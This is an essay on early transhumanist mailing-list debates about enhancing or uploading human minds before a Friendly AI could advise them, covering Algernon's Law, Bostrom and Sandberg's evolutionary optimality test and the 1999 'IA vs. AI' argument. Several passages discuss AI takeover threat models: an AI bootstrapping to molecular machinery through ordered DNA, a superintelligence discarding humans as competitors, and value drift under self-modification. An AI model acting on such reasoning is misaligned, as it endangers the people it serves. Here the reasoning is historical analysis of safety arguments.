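# Whether humans should modify their own minds before a Friendly AI can advise them

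## What transhumanists meant by self-improvement and Friendly AI

Transhumanism is a loose movement whose members want people to be free to use technology to live longer, think better and feel better than human biology allows. It took its present form in the late 1980s and the 1990s, largely on internet mailing lists. On two of those lists, Extropians and SL4, members argued about when people should modify their minds. Some wanted to alter their brains, or move their minds into computers, as soon as it was possible. Others thought people should wait until someone had built a trustworthy artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, that could tell them which alterations were safe.

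Transhumanists regard human nature as unfinished. They hope that some people now alive will become "posthuman", with health, intellect and emotional range well beyond what any human has had. They suspect that unenhanced people can understand what matters in a posthuman life about as poorly as a chimpanzee can understand what matters in a human one, so there may be things worth having that nobody can yet appreciate. That is a reason to explore enhancement, but it also makes a change hard to judge beforehand, because people may learn which parts of themselves they can spare only after they have already changed to some degree. Transhumanists favour caution because they treat human extinction, or any permanent crippling of humanity's prospects, as the one disaster to avoid above all else. But they also worry about delay, because in the early 2000s about 150,000 people died every day without having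 been offered the choice to become posthuman.

A person can hold all of this without any view on superhuman machines. Bostrom states in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence or uploading being feasible. The transhumanists who argued over whether to wait for an AI adviser were those who thought such things were coming, perhaps soon.

### The two mailing lists

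The Extropians took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to the United States, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell in 1990. The chronology in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the Institute's email list to 1991. The Observer (1995) sent a reporter to meet some Extropians in a Culver City apartment, where the guests were programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

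Transhumanists disagreed about how closely Extropianism was tied to libertarian politics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that Extropians were transhumanists who added something like anarcho-capitalism. Max More objected that the Extropian Principles had never contained it, and Bostrom (1997) apologised for the mistake in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, nonetheless included "anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the favourite topics of the Extropians list. It seems a fair guess that people used to arguing in those terms would see their own brains as their own business and resent a machine with the power to refuse them.

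Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI theorist, is the central figure in the early dispute. He wrote the 1999 description to announce a new, restricted mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence as fast as possible. He reported standing complaints that the Extropians list had too little practical talk, nobody with the resources to act, and too many poor posts. The new list's charter ruled out philosophy, ethics and "personal improvement techniques", and referred anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians list. So by 1999 Yudkowsky was already treating self-improvement and the pursuit of the Singularity as separate activities.

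SL4 followed around 2000. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes it as a split from the Extropians for people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking technologies. According to the memoir, the biggest topic was whether a general AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous.

The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised. People at SL0 are comfortable with everyday technology. SL1 covers virtual reality and living to a hundred, and SL2 covers medical immortality and major genetic engineering. SL3 covers nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading and modest increases in intelligence. SL4 is the Singularity, including the complete rewriting of minds. Making a human somewhat smarter therefore ranks one level below rebuilding a human mind. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's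 Scale of Future Shock Levels* told readers they could find their own level by noticing that the levels below it seem boring and those above it seem flaky.

Yudkowsky meant the shock level scale to measure what no longer shocked people, and he complained in an October 2000 post, *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, that nearly everyone used it for what fascinated them. The scale doesn't measure belief either. A self-described former Singularitarian, commenting under *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, was happy to discuss the wildest scenario without expecting it to happen. A high shock level is therefore no evidence that a forecast is right, though a community that ranked people this way might come to think so.

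SL4 also had a moderator's rule that favored advanced topics over the basics, so posters could leave their premises out, which makes the list hard for outsiders to follow. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one. The Extropians record is weak for the early years. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quotes another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, as saying that only paying members could read the list then, nobody was allowed to copy posts elsewhere, and no one kept an archive. Still, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces an explorer that holds 256,000 messages from twenty years. These are enough to establish what particular people argued on particular days, but they are a poor guide to what most members thought.

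### Kinds of self-modification

Self-modification here means deliberately changing one's own brain or mind through drugs, surgery, implants, genes or software, as opposed to ordinary learning. The Extropians called it "neurohacking" when the aim was to change how one thinks. For someone deciding whether to wait for advice, the most useful difference between the methods they discussed is how far each can be undone.

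Stimulants and other drugs are the easiest modifications to reverse, because the body clears most of them within hours or days. Anything the person learned or decided in the meantime remains, as does any dependence they developed.

The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI, defines a brain-computer interface as technology for directly reading and manipulating biological neurons. A user can switch off an implanted interface, and a surgeon can usually remove it, but the operation has lasting effects and the brain will have adapted to the device. Surgery that destroys brain tissue cannot be reversed.

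Genetic changes are even harder to reverse. Undoing one in an adult would take a second intervention at least as good as the first, and that would not restore a brain that had already grown or rewired under the new genes. A person altered as an embryo has no earlier self to go back to, and may pass the change on to their children.

Uploading, the transfer of a mind into a computer, comes last, and it fits the ordering awkwardly. The classic method on the lists was the "Moravec transfer", named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. A microscopic robot enters the brain, studies one neuron until it can predict the neuron's outputs, then replaces the neuron and takes over its work. If the theory is right, once this has been done for every neuron, the person is running on a machine without ever having lost consciousness. The original brain is gone, so the transfer can't be undone. But the mind is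 now software, which technically makes later changes the most reversible of all. Someone could save a copy before each change and restore that copy if the change went badly, which no biological patient can do.

A change that is technically reversible may never be reversed, because the changed person may not want to go back. Transhumanists borrowed the word "wirehead" from a Larry Niven story about people who run a current into their own pleasure centres. A wirehead can pull out the plug but does not want to. Similarly, a saved copy of an uploaded mind is useful only if the altered mind, or somebody else with the authority, chooses to restore it. This is the problem of value drift, a change in what a person or machine wants that the earlier self would have rejected. When a drug wears off by morning, the old self can reconsider, but a lasting change to someone's desires may not allow that,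 even if the procedure for undoing it is simple.

### Why one route was supposed to decide the future

Intelligence amplification (IA) means making people more intelligent, whether they are living or not yet born, as opposed to building a new intelligence from scratch (AI). In *The coming technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) considered both among four ways that something smarter than a human might appear: an AI, a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years.

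Vinge also thought that competition between humans made the Singularity inevitable, but that people could still influence how it began, much as a small disturbance sets off an avalanche. *The Coming Technological Singularity* concedes in the same passage that the right nudge may not be clear. On this view, people could choose only which route to push, which is why the order of developments mattered so much.

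Writers on the lists called the far end of these routes superintelligence, a "Power", or an "SI". Yudkowsky's glossary records a suggestion that "transhuman" should mean three or four times human mental capacity, "superintelligence" a hundred or a thousand times, and "Power" billions or trillions of times the computing power of everyone on Earth. It also distinguishes weak superintelligence, which is human thought run much faster, from strong superintelligence, which differs from human thought roughly as a person's thought differs from a chimpanzee's. An upload on fast hardware would immediately be superintelligent in the weak sense, even if the quality of its thinking did not improve. The glossary defines the Singularity as the point at which technology first produces any greater-than-human intelligence.

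Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect the first such mind to determine what came after. He thought even a small advance past the human level would be a major change, comparable to the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He also thought intelligence turns into physical power quickly. For example, a mind that could work out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn it into protein, and use the results to bootstrap its way to molecular machinery in about the time the two laboratories took to fill their orders. If the mind could also improve its own design, he argued, its short lead would become permanent.

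Much of the later quarrel depends on this argument, and a reader can accept its first step while doubting the second. Someone who expects many people and machines to improve gradually, each checking the others, has much less reason to care which crosses the line first. Yudkowsky and those who agreed with him did not expect such a gradual process. By 2004 the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit where he worked, listed AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, other biological augmentation and brain emulation as separate technologies leading to the same event. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, reports the Institute's best guess that AI would arrive before brain-computer interfaces, and concludes that anyone who wanted to protect the outcome had to protect the AI.

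"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for what that protection had to achieve. *Creating Friendly AI* uses the term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, however much further it later advances. The last condition is the hardest to meet because it rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed, and Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold such a machine by force. The AI therefore has to keep the right goals while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky compared it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not, because doing so would have been wrong by his existing values. Value drift is thus a risk for the AI as well as for the person it is supposed to advise, and an AI that has not solved the problem for itself is a doubtful guide for anyone else.

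### Three questions that the posts run together

Much of the confusion in the old threads comes from treating three questions as one.

Asking whether a given change is safe for the person who makes it is close to asking an ordinary medical question, with the added worry of whether the patient will still want what they used to want. Yudkowsky's "Algernon's Law" of 1996 bears on this safety question. It holds that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage.

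A change that is safe for the person who makes it may still endanger everyone else. A botched implant mostly hurts its owner, but an upload who thinks a thousand times faster than the rest of humanity might be in excellent health and still be the most dangerous person alive. The upload's consent does not help here, because the other people at risk have not agreed to the change.

Whether people or machines should be improved first depends on how the two options compare. Someone can think enhancement is very risky and still want it to come first because they think AI is riskier, or think enhancement is fairly safe and still want it to wait.

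The frequently asked questions in *Creating Friendly AI* include whether an uploaded human, or a community of them, would make a safer first superintelligence than an AI. Yudkowsky replies that in an ideal world the Friendly AI should go first, even if you already had a working uploading device. His reason is that programmers could test the AI in ways no human could bear, by running a simulated version of it with half its mind shut down, bugs in its code and false information in its memory, and seeing whether it still chose well. He bases this order on the safety of everyone else and does not address whether uploading would harm the person uploaded. The comparison is also lopsided, since it sets an AI that has passed every test against an ordinary human who has passed none. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this when he turns to the imperfect world, where he would accept a less thoroughly proven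 AI if the extra risk were small next to the risk of nanotechnological war, engineered plague or an unFriendly AI while everyone waited.

The reverse inference also fails, because the risk that brain surgery might damage the person who has it does not imply that AI should come first. That conclusion needs a further premise about what damaged or enhanced people would do to others, or about how much an AI would know.

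### Advice and veto

"Wait for a Friendly AI" can also mean different things depending on what the AI would be allowed to do. An AI adviser predicts what a change will do and leaves the decision to the person. Under an AI veto, no change to a human mind goes ahead unless a Friendly AI has judged it acceptable. Both roles require knowledge and honesty, but a veto also requires power over everyone who might disobey. Mistakes are worse under a veto, because people can ignore bad advice.

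Yudkowsky describes AIs at several points along this range. Some take part in political debates and are trusted because they have been fair before. Others make decisions that humans hand over because they keep getting them wrong. Between these, he imagines an AI that works for an advertising company but refuses to target cigarette advertisements, telling its employer to buy a mindless tool instead. The employer has that alternative, but if a single AI controlled the only equipment that could safely rewrite a brain, the same refusal would work as a veto.

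The most far-reaching proposal is the "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke certain rules. Yudkowsky's examples of forbidden requests are killing someone, taking more than one's share of resources, and uploading or upgrading a person against their will. As described, a Sysop could physically block almost anything, but its rules protect people from one another and would not stop a consenting adult from making a foolish change to their own mind. Yudkowsky did not insist on the scheme. He wrote that the AI would have to work out whether a Sysop was a good idea, based on its predicted consequences.

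So even an all-powerful Friendly AI does not automatically hold a veto over self-modification. Justifying a veto requires arguing that people need protection from their own requests as well as from one another. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition describes an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The proposal makes such an argument possible, since what people would want may not be what they ask for.

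## The 1990s: Why easy gains in intelligence were expected to carry a cost

The best-known early argument that enhancement has drawbacks comes from Yudkowsky's "Algernon's Law", which he subtitled a practical guide to neurosurgical intelligence enhancement with current technology. He wrote it as a teenager, in one week of November 1996, and revised it in February 1999. Algernon is the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. An operation makes first the mouse and then a man brilliant, but both lose what they gained.

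### From mutations to surgery

Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that any simple major enhancement to intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage run roughly as follows:

1. The human brain grew quickly and recently, in evolutionary terms, so most of its mental machinery is new.
2. New machinery has had little time to become entangled with everything around it, so mutations should still be able to improve it easily.
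3. Yet the large improvements seem to have stopped, and average intelligence creeps upward at best.
4. Any simple mutation that greatly raises intelligence has therefore probably occurred already and failed to spread, because its side effects cost its carriers more than the intelligence gained them.
5. A surgeon or chemist who makes the same change should expect the same side effects.

The conclusion applies only to changes that are both simple and major, and the expected disadvantage is evolutionary, meaning that people with the change would have left fewer surviving descendants in the conditions under which humans evolved. The cause might be seizures or madness, but it might also be a bigger appetite.

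The argument is weakest where it relies on the brain being new. Recently evolved features may well be easy to improve, but mutation and selection have also had less time to find the improvements. The argument requires that this search was fast enough to have finished, and Yudkowsky's main evidence is that big improvements no longer seem to be appearing.

The inference from mutations to surgery is also shaky, because some changes that are simple for a surgeon, such as implanting an electrode, cannot arise by mutation.

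Yudkowsky knew Algernon's Law had exceptions, and people kept emailing him more of them. He replied that the law was a tool like Murphy's Law, which engineers need to know even though many things that could go wrong don't. A clever designer could get around the law, he wrote, but "it can't be outwitted by accident".

### Paying the price on purpose

He proposed two ways of getting round it, and expected a price in both cases.

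"Specialization" means enlarging one mental ability at the expense of others. Yudkowsky guessed that each emotion had evolved to activate particular abilities. Despair, for example, would activate the analysis of causes, and frustration the ability to combine small parts into a larger design. An implant, perhaps adapted from the stimulators used for epilepsy, would keep one emotion switched on. The linked ability would then be constantly active, and a child's growing brain would give it neurons that would otherwise have served other abilities. He thought the resulting "Specialist" might lose more ability overall than they gained. He still favoured the idea, because even one person who could think in a new way would widen the range of problems humanity could solve, and because a happy Specialist could tolerate a few mental weaknesses.

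Yudkowsky's research plan started with brain scans, then moved to chimpanzees, which would carry implants for a year, and then to children. He required the children's own consent instead of their parents'. It is hard to see how a child could give informed consent to this. Yudkowsky wrote that there was basically no way to predict the side effects, and that the only way to learn which abilities would suffer was to try it.

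"Reengineering" means removing a trait that selection favoured but the person does not want. Yudkowsky's main targets were boredom and burnout. He thought people run out of mental energy because evolution could not control which goals they chose, so it limited how much effort they could put into goals that did nothing for reproduction. Drugs, or a weak current in one of the brain's pleasure pathways, might supply steady motivation.

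But frustration is useful. Yudkowsky contrasted people with the Sphex wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow and goes inside to check before pulling it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and one wasp did so forty times. A person would get frustrated and try something else. Someone who felt no frustration might keep working at a method that could never succeed, so Yudkowsky suggested blocking only the signal by which frustration turns into boredom. His most attractive idea was an off switch, or just a warning light, for the habit of explaining away flaws in one's own arguments. He thought it would be cheap and reversible, would work in adults, and would add as much to intelligence as all his other techniques combined.

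Yudkowsky also offered himself as evidence. He believed he was a natural Specialist, unusually good at tracing causes but unusually short of energy and poor at everyday planning. He scored 1410 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, at eleven, and a year or two later his mental energy collapsed so badly that he couldn't get through a morning of school. His case is weak evidence, because he admitted that he had misread the statistics on his score, having skipped a grade, and that he had put most of the supporting details into words only after he had the theory. His other candidates included dyslexia, manic depression and hyperlexia, a condition in which children read very early but struggle to understand speech. He chose them because each seemed to pair a talent with a difficulty, so his list left out people who have the talent without the difficulty.

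### Bostrom and Sandberg's exact version

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg turned the same thought into a test for individual proposals. Both then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They drew on evolutionary medicine, which explains diseases by what selection did and did not favour.

They define an enhancement as an intervention that improves some subsystem of a person beyond its normal healthy state, or that adds a new capacity. An enhancement need not be desirable. Better sweat glands would count, and so would a better memory with intolerable side effects. They pose an "evolutionary optimality challenge" to any proposed enhancement by asking why people have not already evolved to be that way. In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe ask this about a "beneficial enhancement". The added word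 is needed because there is no puzzle about why people lack an enhancement that does them no good.

They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed tradeoffs.** The change would have been a bad bargain for hunter-gatherers but is a good one now, because people have new resources or face new demands.
- **Value discordance.** The change still reduces the number of descendants a person leaves, but it gives them, or society, something they value more.
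- **Evolutionary restrictions.** The change would have helped even hunter-gatherers, but evolution could not produce it, was stuck at a design that every small step made worse, or has not had enough time.

In biology, a tradeoff occurs when improving one function worsens another, usually because the two share a limited supply of energy, space or time. Biologists call a tradeoff optimal when shifting it either way would have left fewer descendants, counting those of relatives who share the same genes. Evolution makes tradeoffs "reasonable" only in this sense, so they can still be terrible for the person who lives with them, as sexual jealousy and chronic anxiety may be. A sensible person could therefore accept a change even if it had exactly the evolutionary disadvantage that Algernon's Law predicts.

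### One example: a brain that uses more energy

A drug or genetic change that let the brain use more energy might help people think harder for longer. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. In newborns it uses about 60 per cent. Bostrom and Sandberg cite experiments in which mental effort lowered blood glucose by about 5 per cent within fifteen minutes, and others in which extra glucose improved performance on demanding tasks. If more fuel helps, why don't people's brains already use more?

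They answer that conditions have changed. Food was often scarce while humans evolved, and a brain that needed more energy could have made a person starve. People with plenty to eat would just need to eat more. The same reasoning applies to growing a bigger brain before birth. The mother's food supply and the width of the birth canal once limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have eased the second limit.

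That answer removes the objection to a more energetic brain in general, but each method still needs its own check. Caffeine and the wakefulness drug modafinil also give people more usable mental energy, partly by letting them sleep less. Sleep does more than save calories, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so the answer that food is now plentiful does not explain why people need so much sleep.

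Bostrom and Sandberg don't take the brain-energy case further, but their other two answers also fit it. Value discordance would apply if the energy came from fertility instead of food. Selection would oppose the change as strongly today as in the past, but someone who cared more about finishing a proof than about having a third child could reasonably want it. Yudkowsky's explanation of burnout is also a case of value discordance. If people tire because their projects do nothing for their genes, they lose nothing they care about by tiring less.

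This answer holds only if the person can say what the evolutionary disadvantage is and judges it worth accepting. If they can't think of one, they should assume they have missed it. It might be a disease that appears years later, or a slight mental decline that they would never notice or trace to its cause. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the "Doogie" mice, which researchers genetically engineered to have better memories and which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

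To illustrate evolutionary restrictions, suppose that oxygen limits how hard the brain can work. A published design for artificial red blood cells would let a person hold their breath for 3.8 hours, but it relies on materials and pressures that no living cell can manage, which explains why people did not evolve them. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that this explanation is enough only if evolution was also unable to get the same result another way. Bodies can make more ordinary red cells or grow more blood vessels, so if extra oxygen for the brain was beneficial, we still need to explain why selection did not supply it by those means. The reason may be a drawback that the artificial cells would share.

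*What is Algernon's Law?*, an undated critique of the law, offers iodised salt as an improvement that human technology could make and evolution could not. The example is weaker than it looks because iodine restores people who lack it to normal. Bostrom and Sandberg define that as treatment, and Algernon's Law never implied that repairs must have drawbacks.

### How much the test can settle

The question may yield a convincing explanation that favors the change, one that counts against it, several conflicting explanations, or none. Bostrom and Sandberg treat conflicting explanations as an ordinary gamble, to be taken or declined depending on the odds. When there is no explanation, they advise great caution, though they accept that a long record of safe use or good results in animals can be reassuring enough.

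The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the approach wrongly assumes evolution makes organisms close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only makes the test too strict. It will raise false alarms, but a proposal that passes deserves more confidence. That seems right, but a larger worry is that evolutionary explanations are easy to invent and hard to check. Someone who wants a drug badly enough can usually invent an explanation that lets it pass the test, and a false explanation offers no protection.

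The argument is also much weaker against small gains, which spread slowly. If each copy of a genetic variant gives an advantage *s* (0.001 for a 0.1 per cent advantage), the ratio of copies to non-copies grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* in each generation. For the variant to go from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it, that ratio must grow 9,999-fold, which takes about ln(9,999)/*s*, or 9.2/*s*, generations. With a 10 per cent advantage this is 92 generations, or 2,300 years. With a 0.1 per cent advantage it is 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, which is longer than the 200,000 years that Bostrom and Sandberg give as the minimum for the period that shaped human beings. They give these generation counts for a recessive mutation, but the arithmetic fits a mutation that helps everyone who carries it. A recessive mutation would take roughly a thousand times as long, because it helps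 only people with two copies, who are extremely rare at first.

So if a variant would have given a big advantage and people still lack it, it probably has a hidden drawback. We can infer little from the absence of a slightly useful one. But this calculation measures advantage in descendants, while Algernon's Law is about intelligence. A large gain in the ability to do algebra might have given a hunter-gatherer almost no extra descendants, in which case it could have failed to spread even without a hidden drawback.

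Rare variants are hard to interpret for the same reason. Some are rare because they are new. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has spread under selection for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35 per cent of adults have it. Others stay uncommon because they do harm. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a dangerous anaemia, so selection keeps the gene in circulation without making it universal. If researchers found a rare variant in some very clever people, they could not tell from its rarity whether it was new or harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg would want evidence that it arose recently and is still spreading. Even then, a variant that helps in youth can do harm later in life that selection barely acts against. The ε4 version of the gene for apolipoprotein E seems to protect children against diarrhoea, but it raises the risk of Alzheimer's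 disease in middle age.

A designer has the clearest advantage over evolution when combining changes. Yudkowsky hoped for packages of changes that are each harmful alone but make up for one another, which evolution would need aeons to assemble. The appendix shows how evolution can get stuck. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection can't shrink it away gradually, while a surgeon can remove it all at once. A package of brain changes would be far harder to get right. If each change does harm by itself, doctors can't introduce them one at a time and stop at the first sign of trouble, and a patient who loses one may be worse off than before treatment. This method therefore escapes Algernon's Law most completely, but it also requires the most knowledge beforehand.

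### Why this is not yet a case for waiting for an AI

There is therefore good reason to be suspicious of an easy gain. Even treating illness is risky. Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2 to 4 per cent of deaths in the United States, and the evidence behind enhancements is usually weaker than the evidence behind treatments. But the natural response to a suspected side effect is to look for it. Bostrom and Sandberg present their test as an addition to clinical trials, useful for choosing what to try and for recognizing when early results are too good to trust. Animal studies, long follow-up and a preference for changes that wear off also help, and people can use all of these methods without a superintelligence.

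A very capable AI might find hidden drawbacks sooner, and it might be the only adviser able to find them in a package of many interacting changes. That would make it useful, but it doesn't show that every change should wait for it. Biology also can't settle whether a benefit is worth a known drawback. Someone told that a sharper memory will make them more sensitive to pain would still have to decide whether they wanted the sharper memory.

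Yudkowsky did not draw the stronger conclusion from his law either. In the essay he proposed experimenting to deal with unpredictable side effects, and in a July 1999 post he still counted neurosurgical intelligence enhancement among the things he was working on. In the same post he insisted that nobody could upload a person faithfully without help from a mind beyond the human level. He based this on the difficulty of the technology and his belief that human minds are too messy to survive being rebuilt, not on Algernon's Law, which could hardly have supported the claim because it concerns changes simple enough for a mutation to have made.

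## 1999–2002: Enhance people first or build AI first

Yudkowsky made his claim about faithful uploading during a two-week argument on the Extropians list. On 22 July 1999 a subscriber who signed as den Otter wrote that building a superintelligent AI and hoping it would be benevolent was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He was surprised that such fierce individualists were eager to put themselves at the mercy of a machine. The next day Paul Hughes (1999) sided with den Otter in *IA vs. AI*, which gave the argument its name, and complained that supporters of intelligence amplification (IA) seemed to be a minority.

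Max More also preferred improving people. "I have no interest in being superceded by something better," he wrote on 28 July. He wanted to become something better himself, a reason that would apply even if every AI were certain to be kind.

Den Otter's main reason was his fear that a superintelligence would see other minds as competitors and get rid of them. More answered that by the same reasoning adults should keep children ignorant, and that he would welcome a richer and better-educated Africa as a source of ideas and goods. On 1 August den Otter replied that cooperation is for the weak, and that a mind able to build itself more computing power and create new minds for company doesn't need neighbours, who might have conflicting goals or use up resources. More's examples do little to answer this because they involve beings of roughly equal ability, whereas a superintelligence might gain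 more from the matter in a human body than from trading with that person.

The two men still agreed on what to do. In More's view, some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, and it made sense to face them from a position of strength. Den Otter concluded that nobody should experiment with strong AI until people had become transhuman or posthuman.

### Uploading everyone at once

Den Otter wanted a group of people to develop uploading together and then all upload at the same moment, so that nobody could get ahead of the rest. Over several posts, he explained that researchers would first upload animals of increasing complexity, then human volunteers, "preferably people who don't grasp the full potential of being uploaded". He suggested keen gamers. He thought the risk would be small if the procedure left the brain intact and could switch consciousness back and forth between brain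 and machine. After successful tests, the members, perhaps 600 or 6,000, would upload together and increase their intelligence in step. AIs without consciousness might keep the pace even for a while, and a security system would stop anyone from going early.

Billy Brown, another subscriber, had objected at the start that uploading was much harder than its supporters realized. Brown recommended neural interfaces and brain implants, which would bring the first gains in intelligence sooner and let people move into software gradually. Den Otter agreed completely. By "uploading technology" he had meant the whole range of neural enhancements, and he opposed scanning a brain to make a copy because the copy would not be him. But a gradual transition seems hard to combine with a simultaneous one, since people who replace their brains bit by bit over many years have no single moment to synchronize.

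Den Otter hoped that several superintelligences created together would compromise instead of fighting. This is hard to reconcile with what he told More. If a superintelligence is better off without peers, thousands of new ones have a motive to attack each other as soon as one of them pulls ahead. He admitted that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself", but he thought a fighting chance was better than surrender to an AI.

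Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail at the testing stage. In June 1999 he had pointed out that anyone who can upload one human already has a Singularity, because they only need to speed that person up. The first human test subject could therefore become the lone superintelligence that the plan was meant to prevent. This is presumably why den Otter wanted volunteers who didn't understand what uploading could do for them. The whole group's safety would then depend on a volunteer remaining ignorant of this, even though that person might soon be thinking a thousand times faster than the people running the test.

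Yudkowsky also doubted that the group would have time. On 23 July he gave dates that assumed progress continued at its current rate with no Singularity: nanotechnology in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for the average person in 2060. By these dates, den Otter would have to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology for 45 years, hold back AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading for 20. Den Otter cut the first two figures to 25 and 20 years, because he needed only the first wave of uploads to succeed. He added that Yudkowsky's plan left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was ample time to destroy civilization if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed.

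Den Otter made his best objection to the dates on 5 August. Yudkowsky expected almost everything that Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, had ever described to follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. Den Otter asked why uploading would then take another 25 years. Yudkowsky had based his 2040 date on a paper by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, and den Otter pointed out that Merkle had assumed conventional technology. With good assemblers, uploading might arrive in 2020, at the same time as AI. To keep the gap, Yudkowsky needed another reason why uploading would stay hard even with superb tools. He had one, but it was unrelated to Merkle's estimate. No assembler had been built by the end of 2015, so the war that had made everyone hurry had not happened by then either.

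### Why Yudkowsky called early uploaders "suicide volunteers"

In 1999, Yudkowsky supported enhancing human intelligence. When den Otter accused him of calling intelligence amplification a waste of time, Yudkowsky answered that he had never said so. "Neurohacking is a good thing," he wrote, and only uploading was "pretty much a waste of time". He also offered to contribute advice, brain scans and genetic material to any enhancement project den Otter started.

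Yudkowsky expected the first usable scans to be rough and to destroy the brain. He thought a faithful upload would need "a transhuman observer to help", though he admitted he could be wrong. Even a perfect copy would then have to be upgraded, which he thought carried a far higher risk of "destructive insanity" than upgrading an AI did. He wrote that from a strictly selfish standpoint he would rather trust an AI than himself as an upload. In his view, anyone who uploaded before a superintelligence existed to help was a "suicide volunteer".

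He gave little support for the claim about the observer beyond his own reading of the technology. The economist Robin Hanson had taken the opposite view in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson compared copying a brain to "porting" a program to a different kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. A technician would need to know how neurons behave but not how they add up to a mind. But Hanson thought early models that got an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.

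Ordinary human observers could notice failures like those and learn from them, but they might miss a slight change in the values of an upload who otherwise seemed normal. Den Otter argued that if researchers could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, they could probably upload a human. Animal tests would catch crude errors, but researchers can't ask an animal whether its values have changed, and no animal test covers the step from human to superhuman.

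For that step, den Otter proposed that an uploaded person experiment on copies of themselves. The copies would run much more slowly than the original, who would try different settings on them and then delete each copy or merge with it. If a change worked, the original would adopt it and begin another round. The idea is ingenious because it gives the tester plenty of time to react. But only the person's latest version judges each change, so small shifts in values could each pass the test and add up to a large one.

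Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. Den Otter suggested removing their free will. He added that a copy who disagreed could do little about it, because the original was faster and controlled the test. He would be treating the copies much as he feared an AI would treat him.

Yudkowsky's demand for a superhuman helper does not by itself mean that AI has to come first. He wrote that the helper could be a superintelligence produced by either route, so a greatly enhanced human would do. But both that human and the first AI would have to reach that level by modifying themselves, without a superhuman observer qualified to check the changes. Yudkowsky relied on the AI having a clean, elegant design. Den Otter replied that the original program would have bugs, which could grow in unpredictable ways once the AI began changing itself.

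### One per cent against ten per cent

Between 24 and 27 July Yudkowsky compared the two options numerically. With six places in the first group and six billion people alive, he put den Otter's chance of getting a place at one in a billion, then raised it to 1 per cent as an "extremely optimistic" figure. For AI he used a 10 per cent chance that it would be benevolent, which he called "extremely pessimistic". He concluded that "it's 10 times better to concentrate on AI".

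Den Otter thought 1 per cent was too low, because the first group could be much larger than six and hardly anyone else was trying to join it. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed its user 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky replied that he would like better odds too, but that den Otter was offering worse ones.

Ten per cent is indeed ten times one per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The first is one man's chance of a place in the first group, and the second is the chance that an AI treats everybody well. Comparing them makes sense only if everyone outside the first group is doomed. Yudkowsky himself had suggested that if the first uploads were charitable, it would be much safer to belong to the second wave. Suppose uploads are as likely to be benevolent as an AI, at 10 per cent, and that everyone in the first group comes through safely. Someone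 with a 1 per cent chance of a place then survives with probability

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.10) = 0.109,

or about 11 per cent. If nobody in the first group survives as themselves, the figure is still 9.9 per cent. AI's tenfold advantage has disappeared, and the choice depends on whether uploads or AIs are likelier to be kind, and on which can arrive in time.

The sum also leaves out timing. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology before AI, and on 1 August he wrote that his chance of getting AI first was dropping into the thirties. If that chance is 30 per cent, the pessimistic chance of a good outcome from AI falls from 10 per cent to 3. Uploading needs a much bigger discount, because on his dates it comes twenty years later. Yudkowsky made this argument in the same posts, where he complained that den Otter compared how desirable the two futures were and forgot how likely each was to happen before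 a disaster. It is a better argument for AI than the sum, but it depends on dates that den Otter had good reason to question.

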